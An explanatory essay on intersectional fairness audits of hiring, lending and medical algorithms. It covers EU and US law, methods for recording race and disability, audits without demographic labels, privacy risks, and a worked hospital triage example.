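Auditors in Europe may not be allowed to use some demographic labels at all. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, forbids organisations from processing data on race, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on that restricted list. A company can therefore compare men with women fairly easily, but it needs an exception to compare Black women with white women, or disabled women with other women. Without one, auditors are more likely to run a single-axis audit.

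The EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed developers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most hiring software, to use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They first had to establish that other data, such as artificial or anonymous records, would not work. They also had to restrict access to the sensitive data, avoid sharing it, and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

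The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, extends the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. A bank that buys a lending model could therefore check it on its own customers. The European Commission proposed dropping the word "strictly" from the test of necessity, but the final compromise kept it. Privacy campaigners worry that a wider exception gives more companies an excuse to hold records of people's race or health. The safeguards reduce this risk, although the duty to delete the records makes it harder to check later whether a bias has come back.

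Using the permission is optional, and it does not specify which groups to compare. The AI Act separately requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it has no equivalent of New York's table of combinations. The Digital Omnibus postponed that duty, until December 2027 for hiring software. Until then, a European employer may be allowed to count Black women but has no duty under the Act to do so.

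### The federal retreat from disparate impact

American law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without a good enough business reason. Impact ratios matter mostly for disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. According to the order, unequal results do not show unequal treatment, and employers who fear liability for them will choose people by race to balance their figures, which conflicts with merit and with the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment.

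The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates job discrimination, gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

Civil rights lawyers object that many harmful practices leave no evidence of intent. General Motors' seniority rule mentioned neither race nor sex, and hiring software has no motive for a court to discover. They also point out that a president cannot repeal disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Workers can still sue under it even if a president stops agencies from enforcing it.

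The order is right that employers may be tempted to improve an impact ratio by adjusting scores by race, which Title VII forbids. But an employer can still defend a practice that the business needs, and can drop a useless test that screens out Black women without hiring by race. The order makes a stronger case against crude ways of fixing a ratio than against investigating bad ratios.

### Mobley v. Workday

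The best-known American suit over hiring software depends on disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed it part of their hiring decisions. The EEOC had supported Mobley's argument that the law could cover Workday, a year before the executive order on disparate impact.

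In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim. She did not decide whether the software discriminates. The age claim moved ahead first partly because Congress covered race, age and disability in three separate statutes, and the one on age has its own procedure for group claims. Mobley's complaint describes his race, age and disability, but the group claim needs figures only on age, which could hide especially harsh treatment of older Black men.

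### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Its definition of discrimination covered both unequal treatment and unequal impact, based on "actual or perceived" characteristics including age, disability, race and sex. Auditors could have tested combinations of these characteristics, although the law did not prescribe a calculation like New York's.

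The law never took effect in that form. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 after companies complained about the cost. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, due to start in January 2027, that drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and mainly requires that people be told when software influences important decisions about them. People who are rejected will be able to get an explanation and ask for a human review. That may help Nadia correct a mistake in her application, but she can't learn how the software treated other Black women from an explanation of one decision.

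## Other ways to record and examine identity

An organisation can record more about people's identities than the law requires, look for harm without using demographic labels, or begin with the people its software affects. Most of these methods require more resources than comparing the columns already in a dataset, and researchers have tested few of them thoroughly.

### Measuring race in more than one way

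A hospital could ask each patient how she describes her race and what race other people usually take her to be. Health researchers call the second answer socially assigned race. Hanna and colleagues would call it reflected race, because it is the patient's belief about how others see her. To measure observed race, the hospital would have to ask its staff, whose answers could depend on whether they had only seen her or had also heard her speak.

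How others classify a person varies by country. A researcher quoted in *Interactions between genetic admixture, ethnic identity, APOE genotype and dementia prevalence* wrote that Americans clearly labelled the researcher Black, while Brazilians would say White and South Africans would say "coloured".

Recording perceived race helps most when discrimination depends on how someone looks. Suppose 200 patients describe themselves as Black, and staff perceive 150 of them, and no other patients, as Black. Staff undertreat 20 per cent of the patients they see as Black and 10 per cent of everyone else. Of the 200 patients who describe themselves as Black, 35 are undertreated. That is 17.5 per cent, or 7.5 points above the rate for other patients. When patients are grouped by the staff's perception instead, the gap is 10 points, so an auditor who had only self-descriptions would underestimate it by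 a quarter.

The evidence for socially assigned race comes mainly from surveys. *Investigating the Relationship between Socially-Assigned Ethnicity, Racial Discrimination and Health Advantage* found that in a large national survey in New Zealand, people whom others took to be European, or who identified as European, reported less racial discrimination. But the survey relied on people's memories of discrimination, and someone who has been treated badly may conclude that others do not see her as European. A review, *Socially-assigned race and health*, recommends asking about socially assigned race in national surveys, though it notes that few studies have tested whether discrimination explains its link with health.

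For software that analyses photographs, skin colour may be a better measure than race. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) proposes recording hue as well as tone (how light or dark the skin is), and reports differences in datasets and models that tone alone did not reveal. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that the speaker's dialect may matter more for software that detects abusive language, but that a legal audit may still need the protected attribute.

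An auditor therefore needs some idea of how the harm happens before she chooses a measure. Storing several measures protects her if she guesses wrong, but each extra comparison makes her more likely to find a gap by chance.

### Self-description and answers that can change

Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, compare three ways of obtaining a label.

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Main cost |
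|---|---|---|---|
| People describe themselves | Usually the best | Patchy, because many decline | Explaining the purpose and winning trust |
| Someone labels them from photographs or text | Lower | More complete | Paying the labellers |
| Software infers the label from other data | Lowest | Nearly everyone | Cheap, but risky for accuracy and privacy |

Companies often infer people's identities because it is easy. A common American method estimates race from a person's name and postcode, but it can only sort people into census categories, so it could not identify Nadia as both Black and Middle Eastern.

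*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of photographs from Sony AI that researchers can use to test image software. Sony AI relied heavily on self-description. The people in the photographs chose their own ancestry and could select several regions, so Nadia could have entered both sides of her family. They gave their pronouns rather than their gender identity, because pronouns are more often public.

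Participants reported their age, pronouns and nationality as they were when each photograph was taken. Andrews and colleagues (2023) had recommended this in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* because identity changes over time, though they acknowledged that it could burden people whose identities are fluid.

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, and its creators found it challenging and expensive to make, according to Nature Asia. Participants had to pass a short English test and could not live in mainland China or four American states (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). Sony AI wanted roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but it recruited too few older people.

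Participants could choose whether to disclose a disability, and Sony AI published only totals. This protects them, but an outside auditor cannot use the collection to check how software treats disabled Black women.

Organisations that keep data for years can let people update their answers, as Andrus and Villeneuve recommend. A hospital that asked about disability at every visit might record "some difficulty" for Nadia in March and "a lot" in June. If it kept both answers with their dates, instead of replacing one fixed label with another, an auditor could match each answer to the care she received that month.

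People can also describe themselves without choosing from a list. Mirsch and colleagues mention a proposal to use interviews and the Twenty Statements Test, in which people complete the sentence "I am" twenty times. These methods show which identities matter to people, but an analyst still has to sort the answers into groups before comparing rates, so she chooses the categories instead of the form's designer.

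### Recording who chose a label

Nadia's hospital might hold three different records of her race.

| Recorded race | Who chose it | How |
|---|---|---|
| White | Her father | On an old form that allowed one answer |
| Black; Middle Eastern or North African | Nadia | On a recent form that allowed several |
| Black | A nurse | By sight, when Nadia arrived |

Without the second and third columns, the records would look like mistakes. With them, an auditor can use the nurse's answer to check whether nurses treat Black patients worse, or Nadia's answer to find out whom the hospital serves.

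Mirsch and colleagues recommend publishing this kind of information in a datasheet, a document that explains how a dataset was made. Hutiri and Hoag's datasheet for the Sony AI collection lists which labels came from the camera, from the person in the photograph and from annotators. It also warns that nobody can verify self-reported ages and pronouns. A similar datasheet from Broward County would have shown where the racial labels in the COMPAS data came from.

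Documentation takes little effort if the organisation writes it while collecting the data. It lets a reader see what a gap between groups measures, but it does not correct a bad label, and there is little evidence on whether it reduces discrimination.

### Looking for harm without demographic labels

When an organisation has no demographic labels, an auditor can search its other data for groups that fare unusually badly. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. The Dutch student finance agency used the algorithm from 2012 to 2023 to find students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents to get a larger grant. It gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European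 migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

The auditors' software began with all the students in one group and repeatedly split the group in which risk classifications varied most, using only education, age and distance from parents. The auditors set aside a fifth of the data to check that the differences were not due to chance. They found three groups for 2014 and used national statistics to estimate how many students in each had a non-European background.

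| Typical students in the group | Number | Classed as high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students, near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The search succeeded in that the group with the most high-risk students also had the largest share with a non-European background. But this was an easy case, because the auditors' software used the same three facts as the algorithm. The estimates imply that about two-thirds of the students with a non-European background were in the other two groups. Without the national statistics, the auditors would have learned only that the algorithm rated vocational students who lived near home as high-risk, which was already clear from the agency's own rules.

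The method is less suited to small intersectional subgroups. The auditors required at least 5,000 students in each group, and their data did not include gender, so the tool could not have identified migrant women as a group. Holstege and colleagues describe the tool as a starting point for human experts and say it cannot establish unlawful discrimination by itself.

Similar tools collect the examples on which a model makes many mistakes and leave people to work out what they share. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 such collections from a program that detects objects in images. The tools helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but people struggled to form correct hypotheses. For example, a user who sees ten failures involving wheelchairs may conclude that the program fails on wheelchairs, even though it handles hundreds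 of other wheelchair images well. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that people often make this mistake.

Developers can also use worst-group training without demographic labels. Wang, Yin and colleagues warn that the worst-off "group" may then consist mainly of misclassified cases, and that outliers can have too much influence on the model. The training might therefore not help a disadvantaged community at all.

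Inferred labels have a different weakness, which is that errors in them can distort the measured gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves 50 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants, and the two groups are equally large. If software guesses race wrongly for a random fifth of each group, the measured rates are 46 and 34 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. Non-random errors can exaggerate a gap instead. If the software identifies Black applicants mainly by their poor neighbourhoods, the people it labels as Black will tend to be those the lender was most likely to reject.

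*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) combines separate datasets instead of guessing each person's race. For example, a lender may know its approval rate in each district, while the census records each district's racial make-up. Like marginal rates, these district averages only limit the approval rate for Black applicants to a range, which is often too wide to support a conclusion.

### Starting from people

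Complaints and interviews can reveal a problem that no column in the dataset records. A deaf applicant can explain that the transcript of her interview was gibberish, and an auditor can then check other transcripts. But complaints do not give a rate, because nobody knows how many people had the same experience and said nothing. A system with few complaints may be fair, or the people it harms may be unaware of it or afraid to speak.

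Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, developed advice for AI experts who want to work this way. They collected 268 papers that mentioned intersectionality from two AI ethics conferences and kept the 63 that treated it as more than a comparison of subgroups. They extracted 206 recommendations, grouped them into five themes, and discussed drafts with 27 people at a Dutch research institute. The themes are:

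- **Collaboration:** bring in social scientists and people who know the field before defining the problem in technical terms.
- **Reflection:** write down the team's own social position, and ask whether its women or queer members come only from the most privileged part of those groups.
- **Participation:** share control of the project with affected communities, pay them, and give them a safe way to complain.
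- **Power:** work out who started the project, who benefits, who could be harmed and who has a say.
- **Data and metrics:** ask the "zero question" of whether AI suits the problem at all, and combine statistics with interviews.

People may need to complain as a group to do so safely. Vethman and colleagues cite research on borrowers in India that proposed letting people raise concerns anonymously as a group, since some might be too ashamed to challenge a lender individually. They also describe a project in which researchers designed datasets and models together with activists who monitor killings of women.

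The workshop participants doubted they could always follow the advice. Some said funders prefer numbers to interviews, or pay for an AI system whether or not the problem needs one. One asked, "There can be so many intersections. How do you check all of them?" Interviews at least give an auditor a reason to check some combinations first.

The advice is sensible, but Vethman and colleagues did not test whether following it reduces harm. The participants all worked at one institute and volunteered because the subject interested them. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not check their recommendations with activists or people whom AI had harmed, which is a serious gap in a guide that recommends participation.

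### Ten requirements and the case for not using a system

Mirsch and colleagues worked from feminist theory to ten "desiderata", which they regard as minimum requirements.

| Requirement | What a developer might do |
|---|---|
| Question the neutrality of the decision process | Ask whose skills the system fails to recognise |
| Make positionality explicit | Publish the team's background and assumptions |
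| Name oppression precisely | Write "racism" where that is the cause, instead of "bias" |
| Question what social categories mean | Document each label and let people identify themselves |
| Do not rank kinds of oppression | Choose groups for their relevance, even if data on them are scarce |
| Map power | Combine subgroup statistics with case studies |
| Expect small changes to affect groups differently | Follow the results over time |
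| Match the purpose to the context and impact | Consider alternatives, including no system |
| Examine privilege | Check whether the system overrates favoured groups |
| Use algorithms to support justice | Search for neighbourhoods that delivery companies neglect |

The requirement to follow results over time addresses a weakness in most audits, which examine only the decision. Mirsch and colleagues cite an evaluation of a job programme that distributed places fairly by its own criteria but did not reduce unemployment, because the model had underestimated women's risk of long-term unemployment.

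The rule against ranking oppression is harder to apply. A hospital that can afford only twenty interviews has to decide whom to invite. Mirsch and colleagues suggest starting with the people whose disadvantages are least visible in the existing data. This is reasonable, but it still puts some people ahead of others, and somebody has to justify that choice.

They think an organisation should not deploy a system if its foreseeable harms come mainly from social conditions that the system cannot change, or if preventing them would take knowledge or resources that an algorithm cannot provide. They imagine a job placement tool that scores people's German and classes Black migrant women as having "low integration potential". Equalising its error rates would not help if employers were using language as an excuse to exclude migrants. If the job required fluent German, the score might be legitimate,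 so the decision to deploy the tool depends on facts about the workplace.

Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* applies similar reasoning to scores that help judges decide whom to jail before trial. It argues that the greater harm may be jailing people based on statistical correlations, and that collecting demographic data to make the scores fairer would distract from this.

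The main difficulty with not deploying a system is that the organisation still has to make the decision. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, the work went back to caseworkers who had biases of their own. The case for not deploying a system is therefore strongest when the organisation could stop making the decision, or when it has evidence that people would decide better than the software.

Mirsch and colleagues accept that their ten requirements are often complex and costly, and they call for feasibility studies. Until someone does those studies, it is unclear how many organisations could meet all ten.

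### The risks of more detailed data

Andrus and Villeneuve write that discrimination can stay hidden without demographic data. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, many American states and local authorities left race out of their records, which obscured the particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino people. But they also write that detailed data can harm the people it describes.

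One danger is surveillance. American immigration authorities bought mobile phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Such a model can expose people who never shared any data, because it can be used to infer facts about them from data on similar people. Fear of exposure also makes data worse. Users of the dating app Grindr became much less willing to state their HIV status after they learned that the company had passed it to analytics firms.

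Another danger is that officials will misuse a tool for a purpose it wasn't designed for. The US government built PATTERN to predict which prisoners would reoffend and to guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020, the government told prison officials to use it to help choose who could move to home confinement during the pandemic.

Misclassification is a third problem. A wrong label can distress the person it describes and cause an audit to count them in the wrong group. An observer filling in a more detailed form has more chances to choose wrongly.

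Intersectional audits make the dilemma worse, because the combinations that expose harm to a small group also make its members easier to identify. Suppose a hospital treated four disabled Black women in their thirties last year. A colleague might recognise one of them in a published table. The hospital could merge small groups until each had at least ten people, but the merged group might be all disabled women, and its average could hide the harm to these four. It could instead add a little random noise to every count, which would hardly affect the results for a group of 1,000 but could turn two missed diagnoses out of four into none.

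Andrus and Villeneuve put more hope in giving people control over their data. Members of a data cooperative pool their information and decide together how others may use it, while a data trust appoints an independent trustee. Some Indigenous peoples who run their own data collection have rejected outside definitions of tribal membership based on "blood quantum". These arrangements could also let people help define fairness. However, poorer people might feel more pressure to sell their data, and companies have little reason to take part unless the law requires it.

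Andrus and Villeneuve accept the collection of demographic data, but they want organisations to name a specific purpose, report back on what they did, and ask people whether they still agree. That is a good test for an audit, because an organisation with no plan to act on the results exposes people to the risks and gives them nothing in return.

### A hospital triage tool

Suppose Nadia goes to an emergency department with a fever and weak legs. A nurse types a note, and a triage tool combines it with her temperature, pulse and medical history to produce a score. Patients who score 60 or more see a doctor immediately.

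Nadia has a serious infection, and her symptoms alone would give her a score of 75. The tool subtracts 10 points because weakness in people with multiple sclerosis is usually a relapse. It subtracts another 10 because the nurse wrote that Nadia "claims" she cannot stand, and doctors admitted fewer patients with such notes in the past. She scores 55 and waits five hours. Either deduction alone would have left her at 65. The tool has no data on race, but nurses at this hospital write such notes mostly about Black women.

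The hospital later audits 2,000 patients whom doctors found to have needed urgent care.

| Patients | Needed urgent care | Scored too low | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Women | 1,000 | 110 | 11.0% |
| Not Black | 1,560 | 156 | 10.0% |
| Black | 440 | 54 | 12.3% |
| Not disabled | 1,560 | 156 | 10.0% |
| Disabled | 440 | 54 | 12.3% |
| Disabled Black women | 40 | 14 | 35.0% |

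A single-axis audit produces only the first six rows. It counts Nadia once as a woman, once as a Black patient and once as a disabled patient. None of the three gaps is statistically significant, so the auditor would probably report that the tool is fair.

A subgroup audit combines the three labels into eight groups. The rate is 10 per cent in seven of them and 35 per cent among disabled Black women. That group has only 40 women, so the figure is imprecise, but the true rate is probably between 23 and 47 per cent, far above the rate in the other groups. The audit counts Nadia among the 14 women whom the tool scored too low, but it does not show why. It would have put her in a different group if the hospital had recorded her as "Multiracial", or as not disabled because she felt well on the day she registered.

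A mixed audit starts with the same table. The auditors also note how the nurse perceived Nadia's race and how severe her symptoms were that day. They read the notes on all 14 women and rescore the women without the doubtful wording, which raises nine scores, including Nadia's, to 60 or more. They work with a local group of disabled Black women and pay former patients for interviews. Nadia tells them she had warned the nurse that this did not feel like a relapse.

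Two other women say that the hospital sent them home and that another hospital admitted them the next day. No doctor at the first hospital had recorded that they needed urgent care, so they were missing from the table. Including them raises the rate to 16 out of 42, or 38 per cent.

| Audit | What it records about Nadia | What the hospital can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Single-axis | One low score among women, one among Black patients, one among disabled patients | Probably nothing |
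| Subgroup | One of 14 low scores among 40 disabled Black women | Investigate the tool or suspend it |
| Mixed | A score cut from 75 to 55 by her diagnosis and the nurse's wording, despite her warning | Stop scoring the notes, review the rule on multiple sclerosis and retrain staff |

The mixed audit takes longer and costs more, and it leaves five of the 14 low scores unexplained. The hospital also has to repeat the subgroup audit after changing the tool, in case the correction harms other patients instead. It could withdraw the tool, but then the nurses who doubted Nadia would decide alone how long she should wait.
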